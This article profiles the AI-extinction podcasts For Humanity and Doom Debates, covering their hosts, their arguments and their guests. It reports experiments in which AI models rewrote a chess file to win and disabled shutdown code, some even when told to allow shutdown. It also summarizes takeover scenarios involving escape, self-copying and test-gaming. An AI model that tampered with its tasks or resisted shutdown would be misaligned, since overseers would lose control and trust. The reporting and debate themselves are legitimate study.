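# Podcasts That Argue AI May Cause Human Extinction: For Humanity, Doom Debates and Similar Shows

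## What the shows are and the claim they argue

Since late 2023, a small group of podcasts has focused mainly on the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. The two best known are *For Humanity*, which the former television journalist John Sherman makes for general listeners, and *Doom Debates*, in which the software entrepreneur Liron Shapira argues with his guests. Many technology podcasts cover the danger occasionally, but their hosts usually ask questions and keep their own views in the background. Sherman and Shapira host advocacy podcasts. They tell listeners that catastrophe is likely and ask them to help prevent it. Critics call people who hold this position "doomers", and Shapira uses the word for himself.

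Sherman persuades mostly by testimony. The listing for *For Humanity*, on his channel, the AI Risk Network, describes a podcast for "regular people" that is solely about extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The guests on an early episode, which the network dates to December 2023, were mothers. In a 2026 episode, Sherman explained the case for extinction risk to Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Virginia. She had not heard anyone lay it out that way before, so listeners heard a newcomer react to it. Much of that episode was about electricity bills and local jobs, so the podcast is no longer solely about extinction.

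In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, Shapira (2026) told a class of trainee video makers that he finds well-informed guests, asks why they do not put the chance of doom above 50%, and argues with them to try to change their minds. He also said that only his and Sherman's shows plainly tell a mainstream audience that the chance is high. That is true at best of regular talk shows, because YouTube channels such as Rational Animations and Rob Miles's have explained the same danger for years, mostly in scripted videos.

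The shows began in this order:

- ***For Humanity*, around the end of October 2023.** Sherman interviews researchers, campaigners and members of the public. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that later hired him, dates the launch to late 2023. A notice of 1 November 2023 presented the first episode, and the seventh followed on 14 December, which fits a weekly schedule.
- ***Doom Debates*, 10 June 2024.** Shapira debates guests and records replies to other people's interviews. A dated copy of the feed for Doom Debates opens with a debate against a guest named Kelvin Santos, two days before the episode that introduced the show. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* (2024) lists the two in the same order.
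- ***Warning Shots*, 22 July 2025.** Sherman, Shapira and the animator Michael Zafiris discuss the week's AI news. The date is that of the first episode as Doom Debates cross-posted it.
- ***Artificial Insanity*, start date uncertain.** This is another show about AI risk.

### Why they appeared from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that March, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning since the early 2000s about superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built such a system under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. Sherman traces his show to that article. According to Brockel Press' *John Sherman literally everyone on earth will die thats what he wrote* (2023), he called himself an optimist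 and a lover of technology, and said the article had changed his outlook on the future.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement helped anyone planning a show for the general public, because a host with no technical standing could now point out that the people building AI admitted the danger themselves. Sherman still opens his case that way. However, the signatories committed themselves to less than he does. They gave no probability and did not ask anyone to stop building AI. They also gave no date, while the *For Humanity* listing puts the danger "as soon as 2-10 years"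 away.

Each host also had a grievance, Sherman's about consent and Shapira's about other podcasts. The notes to Sherman's episode with the mothers include a complaint about young men in technology who think they have the public's permission to gamble with its life. Shapira told the trainees he was "hate-listening" to interviews in which people such as the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the danger as just mathematics while the host would "nod along". He had already argued the point in live audio debates on X, including one in September 2023 against a group of accelerationists, who hold that AI should advance as fast as possible. He later republished that recording on *Doom Debates*. The new show let him respond to interviews he hadn't been invited to join, and within its first two weeks he had recorded a rebuttal of the psychologist Steven Pinker's appearance on another podcast.

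### P(doom)

Both hosts give a P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Shapira's is about 50% over roughly twenty years. He does not claim precision and would accept anything from 10% to 90%, but he finds a figure below 10% "kinda crazy". Sherman gave 75–80% in April 2026, on a timeline of two to five years. Shapira reports in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that Hanson, an economist, was below 1% when they debated in July 2024.

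Speakers who estimate the chance of doom do not all answer the same question. One of the trainees told Shapira that his figure was about 80% if somebody builds superintelligence, and lower overall because people might decide against building it. Someone with the same fears could report only the lower figure. The hosts also differ in what they claim. Sherman thinks disaster is more likely than not, while Shapira thinks the odds are even, although he has called doom "extremely likely" in an episode note.

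### The argument in four steps

Neither host claims to have invented the argument. Shapira, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, credited his version to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He has given it in five points and, elsewhere, in three claims, while Sherman puts it in everyday language. Combined, it comes to this:

1. AI will become far better than people at bringing about the results it aims for, probably soon.
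2. Its developers will not be able to make sure that it aims for what people want.
3. Whatever its goals, it will tend to gather resources and protect itself, because both help with nearly any goal.
4. Once it is more capable than humanity, people will be unable to regain control, and they will get no second attempt.

Shapira begins by pointing out that tigers are stronger and faster than people, yet people keep tigers in zoos. He attributes this to what he calls outcome steering, which means picking a result, such as a finished building or a won game of chess, and working backwards to the actions that produce it. Chess programs already do this better than any human, but only in chess. The human brain weighs three pounds and runs on twenty watts, and Shapira sees no reason why a machine that engineers design from scratch and run on megawatts should stop at the same level. An audience member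 objected that one naked person in a tiger's cage would fare badly, because human power comes from thousands of years of cooperation, and that a machine able to beat a single brain would still be far from able to beat humanity. Another listener answered that, with exponential growth, a machine would close that gap in only a couple of years, which is true only if the growth continues.

The word "soon" is harder to defend. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira (2026) debated a series of challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, in June 2026. One of them, Igor, thought that training a vastly superhuman system might need more electricity than the world has, and did not expect such a system before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon, and later that 2050 would still be "pretty soon". Four months earlier he had told the trainees to expect superintelligence in the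 next two years and probably within ten. A claim that covers such a wide range of dates is hard to refute, and Shapira said that he has no better insight into dates than the forecasters do. Sherman's guest Jon Billow, whose firm installs electrical equipment in data centres, raised a similar doubt on air. He said that about five manufacturers supply the critical power equipment and all have long backlogs, and guessed that a data centre promised in one year would really take five to seven. Billow regards the delay as time to prepare, so he questions the urgency of the danger but does not dispute that it exists.

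An AI that is good at achieving goals would be harmless if people could choose its goals. On this point Shapira appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good values. Peter Clark, another challenger at LessOnline, rejected the thesis, arguing that minds value life more as they become more intelligent, and that people already forgo hundreds of millions of dollars in timber to protect the spotted owl. Shapira answered by describing a machine that compares the present state of the world with a target state and finds the actions that lead from one to the other. It will do this for any target, including a world in which all humans are dead. If such a machine can exist, a system can be highly intelligent without being good. That makes a murderous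 superintelligence possible, but the hosts' argument requires a murderous, or at least indifferent, superintelligence to be likely.

To argue that extinction is likely, Shapira points to how companies train and test AI. He says developers mostly judge a system by its outward behaviour, which it could game in the way a clever student gets top marks by finding flaws in the exam. A challenger named Ishan replied that a new neural network is blank, with no wish to kill anyone that training must then hide. When a current model lies about code it has written, he said, its developers have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Shapira did not answer this directly. He compared superintelligent, self-copying AI to the origin of life, which would have sounded absurd if someone had predicted it five billion years ago. Ishan said that the prediction would still have needed evidence, and the audience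 voted to move on before Shapira could finish his reply. Ishan made the stronger argument, because one surprising event in the past is little evidence that another is coming.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, offered better evidence on *For Humanity* in 2026. His team had AI models play chess against a much stronger program, and some models found the file that stored the position and rewrote it in their own favour. Shapira can call this the student cheating on the test, but Ishan could also cite it as support for his view, because the models did what the task rewarded. Both readings imply that developers do not reliably get the behaviour they intend, and this step of the argument requires only that.

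Instrumental convergence, another of Bostrom's terms, is the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A machine that has been switched off cannot finish its work, whatever that work is. Ladish's team tested something close to this by having models solve mathematics problems on a virtual computer, then notifying them that the computer was about to shut down. Some models found the shutdown code and disabled it so that they could finish. Ladish said that models still did this a meaningful share of the time when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. He presented the result as a measurement, not a catastrophe, and added that current models do not yet appear to have strong long-term goals. The result supports the claim for one short task, but the hosts' argument requires it to hold for plans on the scale of the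 world.

Shapira often defends the point with an argument closer to natural selection. If some AIs are content to leave room for people while others copy themselves and take whatever they can, the second kind will eventually own most of the resources, and the kindness of the first will matter little. People have nothing against ants, he says, until the ants are "squatters on prime real estate". This argument requires only that a few AIs seek power and that nobody stops them. Santos, the guest in the first *Doom Debates* episode, thought that economic competition would stop them, since AIs that trade with people would have reason to uphold property rights, and that humans could keep a share of the world's capital. Shapira called such scenarios wishful thinking.

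The last step in the argument is that people could not repair a superintelligence after it failed. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and fixing them. Shapira argues that superintelligence would end that process, because the first serious failure would also take away people's ability to tinker. A listener named Danny doubted that software could do this. He wrote that an AI without a robot army would need humans to carry out its plans, and that even a great football coach loses with an uncooperative team. Shapira describes a superintelligence as able to hire people and manipulate a million of them at a time, which would answer the objection if AI gains those abilities. At LessOnline, a challenger named Slava expected advanced AI to consist of many agents passing messages that people and simpler programs could monitor. Shapira agreed that such a system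 would be easier to inspect, but he worried about a version that escapes and copies itself, since it would have every reason to avoid being transparent.

Shapira also has an argument for listeners who think engineers will solve the problem of goals. Even if each AI obeys its owner, he says, many owners with superhuman AIs would be in an arms race too fast and unstable for humanity to survive. The audience at LessOnline challenged this more strongly than anything else he said. William said that the leading companies are perhaps a month ahead of the next ones, and that an obedient superintelligence could use that month to prevent dangerous rivals. Shapira accepted that this would be a good outcome. Marius asked whether a single winner wasn't the most likely outcome, and Shapira said that he had not thought about it and "could go either way". His claim requires several competing powers, but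 he gave no reason to expect them rather than a single winner. Another challenger thought that a rogue AI might cause mass death but that other AIs would prevent extinction. Shapira answered only that complicated transitions between many parties are deadly by default, which does not show that nobody would survive.

Schlossberg heard the case from Sherman and accepted the danger, but not most of the steps in the argument. She feared a machine that makes a mistake too large and too fast to reverse, rather than one that wants people gone, and she did not believe that current models are self-aware. Her comparison was the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than *The Terminator*.

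## For Humanity: a television journalist's show for general listeners

John Sherman was a television news reporter and then moved into commercial video before he took up AI. When the podcast began, he was chief executive of a video company, Storyfarm. Two days after the first episode, a friend announced the show on the blog Brockel Press and listed Sherman's prizes, including a national Emmy, sixteen regional Emmys and a Peabody Award, one of the highest honours in American broadcasting, which he won at 29. CAIS cited the same main awards when it hired him in 2025. Neither CAIS nor the friend mentions any training in computer science.

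Sherman made the podcast alongside his job, and the two overlapped for at least the first year. In 2024 listeners joined a weekly community meeting through Storyfarm's Zoom account, and some show notes still published by the AI Risk Network list the company's website as the podcast's. A few of those notes read like marketing copy written for search engines. The notes for an October 2024 interview about money for AI safety and emergency planning include a claim that the topic could help readers with "achieving your goals and enhancing your well-being".

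### What he took from broadcast news

Sherman advertised episodes before releasing them, as television stations do with their reports. According to the AI Risk Network's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, he released a 90-second trailer on 25 October 2023 and the first episode, "Please Look Up", five days later. For the next year, he usually published a trailer on Monday and the episode on Wednesday. The third episode, under half an hour long, focused on the fact that nobody can yet read what goes on inside a neural network, and featured Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and several others. Full interviews began with the fourth episode, when Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, became the first guest. Sherman later added a closing segment that he calls a "celebration of life", and once had to cut its song because YouTube flagged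 the copyright.

Sherman promised listeners that they needed no technical background. The second episode was about alignment, the researchers' word for getting an AI to pursue what people intend. In the episode notes, he explained that he meant human goals and values, "stuff like, don't kill humans", which is easy to follow and fairly close to the real problem. He also claimed there that the makers of AI have "no idea how to control their technology", which was too strong even in 2023. Developers could already train a chatbot to refuse most dangerous requests, but they lacked a method that worked reliably and would still work on a system more capable than its makers. Sherman also swears on air, which television news generally doesn't allow, though in June 2025 he began bleeping the words because of YouTube's algorithm.

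Children come up throughout the podcast. Sherman asked Yampolskiy how parents should talk to their children about extinction. His later guests included a psychologist who studies children and screens, the director of an alliance for children's safety, and a seventh-grader named Dylan Pothier, who came with his mother and his teacher. When CAIS announced his appointment, Sherman put extinction in concrete terms, saying it means "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". Although a seventh-grader's fear is not evidence about the size of the risk, the emphasis on family suits Sherman's complaint about consent, because a parent can object just as reasonably to a 5% risk as to a 50% one if nobody asked her about it.

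From the start, Sherman also promised "heroes and villains", as a reporter might when pitching an investigation. In 2023 he promised that listeners would "meet" them, and the wording in the current listing is "name and meet".

By December 2023 Sherman was telling listeners that the podcast "is not journalism. But it's not opinion either", and in 2024 he called it a long public service announcement. The show's notes introduce him as a Peabody-winning former journalist, so he has a reporter's credentials but declines a reporter's duty to present the other side fairly. Public service announcements normally warn of dangers that experts agree on, such as drunk driving. Experts do not agree that AI will probably kill everyone, but Sherman's disclaimer treats "the end of all life on earth" as the probable outcome.

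### An episode from 2023 and one from 2026

The sixth episode, from December 2023, was about a public debate held in Toronto that June. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI could cause human extinction, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Sherman played highlights with his own commentary. In the trailer's notes, he asked whether listeners wanted to see "the most important issue in human history" properly debated, and gave the sides his own names, "Team Save Us" for Tegmark and Bengio and "Team Kill Us" for LeCun and Mitchell.

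Most of the emotional appeal comes from those two names. LeCun and Mitchell think AI is unlikely to cause extinction, but a listener who first meets them as "Team Kill Us" will find it hard to see this as a judgment about the evidence. Sherman linked to the full debate and to the websites of all four speakers, so listeners could check his commentary. He also linked to an open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments, but he asked listeners for little beyond their attention. He did not always treat the question as closed, and two weeks earlier he had asked Yampolskiy what would follow if the researchers who fear extinction were wrong.

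In June 2026 Sherman interviewed Jeffrey Ladish, whose experiments on chess and shutdown appear in the previous section. He opened with stories listeners might have seen in the news: graduating students booing AI executives, businesses complaining that AI tools cost too much, and towns organising against data centres. According to the AI Risk Network, Ladish, a former Anthropic employee, then described unease inside the AI companies. He said engineers who had used AI to help write code six months earlier were now running twenty AI agents at a time and could barely keep up with the output. He also said that no person reads all the code those agents write, and that he does not read everything his own agents produce. People increasingly use AI to check AI, which he thinks is fine for minor work but dangerous for safety research or the security of critical infrastructure.

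Ladish was more careful about uncertainty than Sherman had been in 2023. He blamed incentives that reward speed and did not call the staff of these companies evil. He also gave reasons for hope, including that researchers can now sometimes detect when a model is considering whether it is being tested, even if its output doesn't mention this. Sherman's request to listeners was again vague. He argued that a town that stops a data centre proves the public has power, and the network asked people to subscribe and write in about the experiments, but not to support a particular law.

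The later episode tells listeners what a named team did and how its models responded, which they can examine for themselves. It is better partly because of the guest, since most of the people Sherman interviews do not run experiments. Sherman still portrays some people as villains. In April 2026 he told the documentary director Daniel Roher that the heads of AI companies hide behind "fake earnestness".

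### Whom he invites

Sherman chooses some guests for their office or expertise. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist at the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, compared the danger in scale to nuclear weapons and said Congress cannot respond fast enough. He hopes governments will learn to verify who is using large amounts of computing power. He also worries that encrypted, anonymous computing could let a criminal or a rogue AI work undetected. David Krueger, an AI professor who contributed to the 2023 statement on extinction, came on to present his new non-profit, Evitable. He believes people have less than five years to change course and doubts research alone will be enough.

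Other guests know about power or public opinion. Peter Sparber, who used to help the tobacco industry defeat regulation, told Sherman that AI companies are using the same methods. Jacob Ward, a journalist who has worked for CNN and PBS, talked about people losing the habit of making their own decisions. He cites Google Maps as a convenience that changes how the brain works, and he considers losing that habit a nearer threat than extinction.

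The table lists the twelve episodes from December 2025 to June 2026, each with its main guest and the view of extinction that the AI Risk Network reports.

| Date | Guest | Occupation | Reported view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Dec 2025 | Bill Foster | Congressman | Compares AI risk with nuclear risk |
| 20 Dec 2025 | Jacob Ward | Journalist | Thinks the loss of human agency is the nearer threat |
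| 17 Jan 2026 | Peter Sparber | Former tobacco strategist | None given |
| 31 Jan 2026 | Maxime Fournes | Head of PauseAI Global | Accepts the risk |
| 14 Feb 2026 | David Krueger | AI professor | Accepts the risk |
| 28 Feb 2026 | Dorothy Bartomeo | Entrepreneur with an AI partner | None given |
| 15 Mar 2026 | Max Winga | Campaigner at ControlAI | Accepts the risk |
| 28 Mar 2026 | Philip Trippenbach | Communications strategist | Wants the public to care about AI risk |
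| 14 Apr 2026 | Daniel Roher | Film director | Undecided between doom and utopia |
| 2 May 2026 | Elena Schlossberg | Data-centre campaigner | Fears a catastrophic mistake, doubts that AI is self-aware |
| 30 May 2026 | Jon Billow | Electrical infrastructure executive | Expects delays that leave time to prepare |
| June 2026 | Jeffrey Ladish | AI researcher | Accepts the risk |

On this record, none of the twelve guests rejects the claim that AI could cause extinction, though Ward comes closest. This count is provisional because the network seldom gives a guest's own estimate, and Sparber or Bartomeo may privately think the idea is nonsense. But Sherman invited no one in those seven months to make the case against it.

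Sherman has occasionally interviewed people who see AI very differently. In February 2025 he spoke to Jad Tarifi, a former Google researcher whose company hopes to see trillions of highly intelligent robots by 2035. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, argued in 2024 that people should discuss how to make AI a "worthy successor" to humanity. His disagreement with Sherman is about what to aim for, not about the danger. Outright sceptics are rarely guests, so listeners usually hear their case from someone who is rebutting it. The show has played clips of LeCun and Mitchell, and in August 2024 Sherman and Liron Shapira went line by line through a column in which David Brooks of the *New York Times* had told readers not to fear AI.

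### From one podcast to a network

Shapira was a regular guest on *For Humanity* before he and Sherman had a show together, and from August 2024 Sherman used his show notes to urge listeners to subscribe to *Doom Debates*. A few weeks after the Brooks episode, Shapira returned to argue with Yampolskiy about P(doom). Yampolskiy put it at 99.999%, Shapira at 50% and Sherman at 75%. Sherman's figure had hardly changed by April 2026, after nineteen months of rapid progress in AI.

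The plan for several shows became public in May 2025, when CAIS hired Sherman to create podcasts that would use humour and "parental instinct" to reach people who do not follow AI. CAIS removed him soon afterwards, but he kept the idea. In a 5 June episode, he announced that he had funding for a new non-profit to communicate extinction risk. On 24 July he presented the AI Risk Network as "five shows, one mission", without naming all five in the notes.

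*Warning Shots*, the weekly news show with Shapira and Michael Zafiris, had started two days before that announcement. Shapira describes it as one of several shows that Sherman runs. On it, Sherman has a regular partner who enjoys arguing. But they mostly disagree about how likely disaster is, not about whether to raise the alarm, so the show lacks a sceptic, as *For Humanity* does.

*For Humanity* came out weekly in 2023. By late 2025 it came out roughly every two weeks, and its interviews had grown from about half an hour to an hour or more.

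### Data centres and an "AI husband"

Sherman had covered topics other than extinction before 2026. He talked to an actor about digital copies of performers in August 2024, and in June 2025 he interviewed Cameron Berg, a researcher who studies whether AI models might be conscious, for nearly two hours. Berg had asked a model to focus on its own focus, over and over, and it began to describe itself as aware. A model trained on human writing might produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything, so the exchange is weak evidence of consciousness.

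The show's mix of topics changed in 2026. Of the ten episodes between January and June, two were about data centres and one was about a romantic relationship with AI. Four were largely about how to campaign or talk to the public, questions that mostly interest activists, although the podcast is meant for "regular people". Only the interviews with Krueger, Roher and Ladish were mainly about the danger of advanced AI and the people building it.

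Schlossberg has fought data centres in Virginia since 2014, when Amazon proposed a campus in her county that needed a new transmission line. Her coalition showed that 97% of the line's power would go to Amazon, and it won after four years. She told Sherman that an electricity company can take a resident's land for such a line and then charge the resident for building it. She wants to slow AI down by making the companies pay these costs themselves, since she believes they are already deep in debt and would build less. Sherman asked how her supporters would react if he came to a meeting and spoke about extinction for ten minutes. She thought many would listen, because people who supply or work with the industry had been shocked when she explained the whole situation to them.

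Billow, who helps to build data centres, estimated in his episode that the United States has about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, a quarter of it for AI, with five more gigawatts under construction and another seven to twelve waiting. He and Sherman disagreed openly about data centres. Sherman had visited Holly Ridge, a small Louisiana town beside an enormous construction site, where dust hangs in the air and residents will not drink the water, and he found it overwhelmingly sad. Billow sees data centres as a feat of human ingenuity that companies could build responsibly.

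Dorothy Bartomeo, a mechanic and mother of five, began using ChatGPT for help with computer code and fell in love with what she calls its "personality layer". She calls it her "AI husband". When OpenAI withdrew the model (presumably GPT-4o, though the AI Risk Network calls it GPT-4.0), she felt grief and panic, contacted a crisis service and spoke to her doctor. She has since joined other users who lost the same model, and has talked about building a robot body for her partner. Her story shows how strongly a person can come to depend on a system that a company can remove overnight, though it doesn't bear directly on extinction.

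Sherman uses these detours to build opposition to unsafe AI. In January Sparber told him that laws and treaties usually fail against a rich industry, and that only making unsafe AI "bad for business" works, through lawsuits, nervous investors and local resistance. Two weeks later Fournes described job losses and data centres as a way to persuade people of the larger danger. At a meeting of PauseAI volunteers in Brussels in March, Sherman presented Sparber's goal as his own definition of winning.

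The weakness of this approach is that the allies may want different things. If Virginia made Amazon pay for its own power lines, many of Schlossberg's supporters would be satisfied, and the company could go on training more powerful AI. Schlossberg wants the whole build-out to slow, but a neighbour worried about her electricity bill may not. Ladish is more hopeful. He thinks people who oppose data centres, even those who give other reasons, have correctly sensed that a few companies are taking large risks on everyone's behalf.

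### What he gains and loses by not debating

Shapira told the trainee video makers that if *Doom Debates* disappeared, Sherman would fill only a little of the gap. He called Sherman "not really the debater type" and said Sherman was "still letting people get away with these bad opinions". Shapira was explaining why the world needs his own show, so he had a motive to stress the difference. His criticism is largely fair, though Sherman can be a persistent questioner.

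In March 2025 Sherman interviewed Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than $650 million in 2021. Sherman asked why the institute was holding on to the money. He then asked Aguirre for $10 million for his own media projects, which he was convinced would make extinction a dinner-table subject on every American street within six months. His question about the institute's spending was good reporting, but he had a stake in the answer because he was asking for some of the money himself.

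Sherman presses guests more on what they will do and how soon than on whether AI could cause extinction. He asked Roher why a system a million times smarter than people would put up with human control if curiosity is central to intelligence. Roher answered that such a system could just as easily become a benevolent guide, and said he would rather talk about what people can do now. A debater would have asked why kindness should be as likely as indifference. Sherman's premise also needed a challenge, because a curious system would not necessarily want independence.

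His approach draws candour from people who would avoid a debate. Bartomeo described her grief and her call for help, and would probably have said less to a host who wanted to prove that the software had never loved her. Schlossberg could respond to the extinction argument in her own terms without defending every sentence. Listeners who have never heard of instrumental convergence may identify with her more easily than with two experts trading objections.

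The drawback is that doubtful claims go out with Sherman's apparent approval. Schlossberg answered the worry about losing a race to China by saying that Virginia alone has more data centres than China, and the AI Risk Network repeated this as fact without giving a source. Even if it is true, the number of data centres doesn't show how much computing power either side has. Billow's guess was only about how long data centres take to build, but the network turned it into advice to multiply any timeline.

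Sympathy for a guest makes such checking even harder. In April 2025 Sherman interviewed the parents of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. Police found Balaji dead in his San Francisco apartment in November 2024, and the authorities ruled the death a suicide. His parents suspect foul play and commissioned a second autopsy, but the authorities have stood by their ruling. Sherman reported the ruling in his notes but titled the episode "Justice For Suchir".

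## Doom Debates: a host who argues with his guests

Liron Shapira started programming at nine and later studied computer science. In 2007, when he was 20, he came across the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then publishing an essay a day. Most of the essays were about how to reason well, but Yudkowsky also wrote that AI was going to kill everybody, as Shapira recalled in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode with the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast. In 2009, Shapira went to Yudkowsky's house once a week for about two months to work beside him, because Yudkowsky got more done in company.

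For years Shapira assumed that humanity had decades to prepare. ChatGPT changed his mind because it seemed to reason flexibly and understand what words meant. By then he was running Relationship Hero, a dating and relationship coaching company. He claims no credentials in AI beyond his degree and thousands of hours spent reading Yudkowsky.

### From Twitter to a show

Shapira first found an audience on Twitter, where he posted signs of danger as they appeared in the news. In one popular post, he pointed out that Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, put the chance of doom at 50%. In 2023 Shapira debated George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving car company, a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did. Shapira remembers some viewers telling him that he had done better than Yudkowsky, which encouraged him, though his memory is the only evidence of these comments.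 He began inviting people he was arguing with on Twitter to record conversations for his personal YouTube channel. He also joined PauseAI's protests, and played the "doomer" on Dr. Phil's television programme and on Jubilee, a YouTube channel that stages arguments.

When *Doom Debates* began in June 2024, Shapira planned to argue each week with whoever had messaged him. Then he debated the economist Robin Hanson, the chemist Lee Cronin and Keith Duggar, who co-hosts the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, and decided that none of them was a better debater than he was. "I don't feel like I'm a debate genius," he told trainee video makers in 2026, but other people seemed to him "inexplicably bad" at it. So he aimed to debate the most powerful people in the field, including Sam Altman of OpenAI.

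He wants the show to make the public aware that AI could cause extinction and to improve public debate about it. He thinks society has too few places where leading thinkers have to defend themselves, and names the Munk Debates, the Oxford Union and presidential debates among the exceptions. He will consider the show a success when people expect any public figure who makes claims about AI to defend them there. In February 2026 he guessed that it was about 1% of the way toward that goal.

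These aims can conflict, because a good debate may leave listeners less worried, which would be a failure for a campaign to raise awareness. Shapira sees no problem because he expects people who examine the case for doom properly to accept it, an assumption that a neutral debating society could not start from.

### How an episode runs

Shapira's preparation varies with the guest. He may listen to eight hours of podcasts in the week before an episode. Before recording with the economist Noah Smith, he listened to thousands of words of Smith's blog posts and made an outline of quotations to ask him about. If a guest works in a field that Shapira can't learn in a week, he asks the guest to help write the outline. For Hanson, he recorded practice debates in which he argued Hanson's side. He called this an "ideological Turing test", which means stating an opponent's view so well that its supporters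 would think the speaker was one of them.

Shapira's episode with the political streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, took much less work, because Bonnell had no settled view and Shapira could use his standard argument. *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End* (2026) opens with a teaser of just over a minute that Shapira cut together from the conversation. He and his producer usually spend a couple of hours on the first minute, since about half the audience leaves during it. This teaser stops just as Shapira asks Bonnell for his final probability of doom, so viewers have to stay to hear the answer.

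After the introductions, a jingle plays and Shapira asks, "What's your P(Doom)?" Bonnell asked what counted as doom and over what period, then put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years at less than 1%. Shapira played a 2017 clip in which Bonnell had told his fans that experts thought advanced AI was thirty to fifty years away. Bonnell said that progress since then would, if anything, have shortened his estimate.

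Shapira spent most of the episode taking Bonnell through the Doom Train, his ordered list of objections to the extinction argument. Bonnell quickly agreed that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. When Shapira asked how confident he was that people would keep control of AI more capable than their own brains, he said 90%, because as a human being he had to be optimistic. That leaves a 10% chance of disaster if such an AI exists, which fits his opening answer only if he thinks the chance of anyone building one in the next century is below 10%. Shapira is good at asking questions that expose gaps like this. Bonnell also got a turn, and spent almost nine minutes on which objections might persuade Shapira. At the end Shapira asked whether Bonnell wanted to change his number, and Bonnell raised it, as the episode's title indicates.

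Shapira tries to find each guest's crux, the point on which a change of mind would change the guest's conclusion. He wants guests to commit to a position he can challenge, but he complains that most of them are evasive. His own format can delay finding the crux. According to Doom Debates, the segment on cruxes in an episode with the researcher Michael Timothy Bennett began 84 minutes in, long after a debate about whether Einstein is smarter than a rock. Eneasz Brodski, a host of the Bayesian Conspiracy, told Shapira that he had "train fatigue" and would rather hear a guest's one or two biggest objections. Shapira thought this was a good point and said he might try to find out those objections in advance.

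Guests rarely change their minds. At the time of that conversation, Shapira could think of only one who had, by five percentage points. This appears to have been Liam Robins, who moved from about 3% to 8%. Shapira described the change as huge in terms of odds, which did nearly triple, although Robins still thought survival far more likely than doom. Shapira says the episodes are useful even when nobody changes their mind, because they record where each guest stands. He calls this the guest's "doom DNA", and he nearly named the show *Doom Train*.

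### The stops on the Doom Train

A guest "gets off" at the objection he accepts. Shapira argues that anyone who rejects them all should have a high P(doom). In June 2025 he took an audience at Manifest, a forecasting conference, through eleven of these objections, or stops. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he later gave many of the answers below to Peter Clarke, the podcaster who had told him at LessOnline that intelligence brings good values.

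1. *AGI isn't coming soon.* Shapira expects another breakthrough on the scale of GPT-4, though he can't say when. He thinks there is about a 40% chance that AI escapes human control by the early 2030s. Hanson gets off here, because he has seen earlier booms in AI fade.
2. *AI can't go far beyond human intelligence.* Shapira told Bonnell that people would see such an AI as a magician, much as dogs see people.
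3. *AI won't be a physical threat.* He thinks it could hack far better than any intelligence agency and win people over one at a time in private messages. It could also spread an engineered disease for two months before anyone fell ill.
4. *Intelligence yields moral goodness.* If a system wants only to copy itself, Shapira says, it will use its intelligence to build factories. He sees no point at which the same reasoning would lead it to value people.
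5. *We have a safe development process.* Companies take comfort from how helpful their models are. He replies that current models do little damage because they can't yet get far without human help.
6. *AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace.* He predicts a sudden jump once AI can pursue a goal from start to finish better than a person can. Such a system, he thinks, could take over a large network of computers within hours.
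7. *AI won't try to conquer the universe.* Shapira relies here on instrumental convergence. He agrees with the researcher Steven Byrnes that power-seeking will become obvious in future systems that work differently from today's chatbots.
8. *Superalignment is a tractable problem.* Superalignment means getting a superintelligence to do what people want. Shapira expects an AI to game its tests, and once it has more power than its makers, they can't set it any more.
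9. *Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace.* He describes obedient AIs as genies that serve rival masters, one of whom might be a terrorist.
10. *An unaligned superintelligence will spare us.* Some people hope that it would trade with humans or find them interesting. Shapira thinks it could make better things than humans could sell it, and that it could study a few people and then kill them.
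11. *AI doomerism is bad epistemology.* The objection is that nobody can know such things about the future. Shapira answers that as a teenager he thought nobody could know whether there are infinitely many prime numbers, until he learned that Euclid had proved it.

His last answer is the weakest. Euclid's proof shows that people can sometimes settle a question that looks hopeless, but Shapira has no proof about AI. He has also partly conceded the ninth stop. A couple of weeks after defending his answer at LessOnline, he told Clarke he was "somewhat convinced" by a scenario in which the first few genies cooperate and govern the world peacefully. He now thinks doom would most likely come from a first superintelligence that doesn't care what humanity wants.

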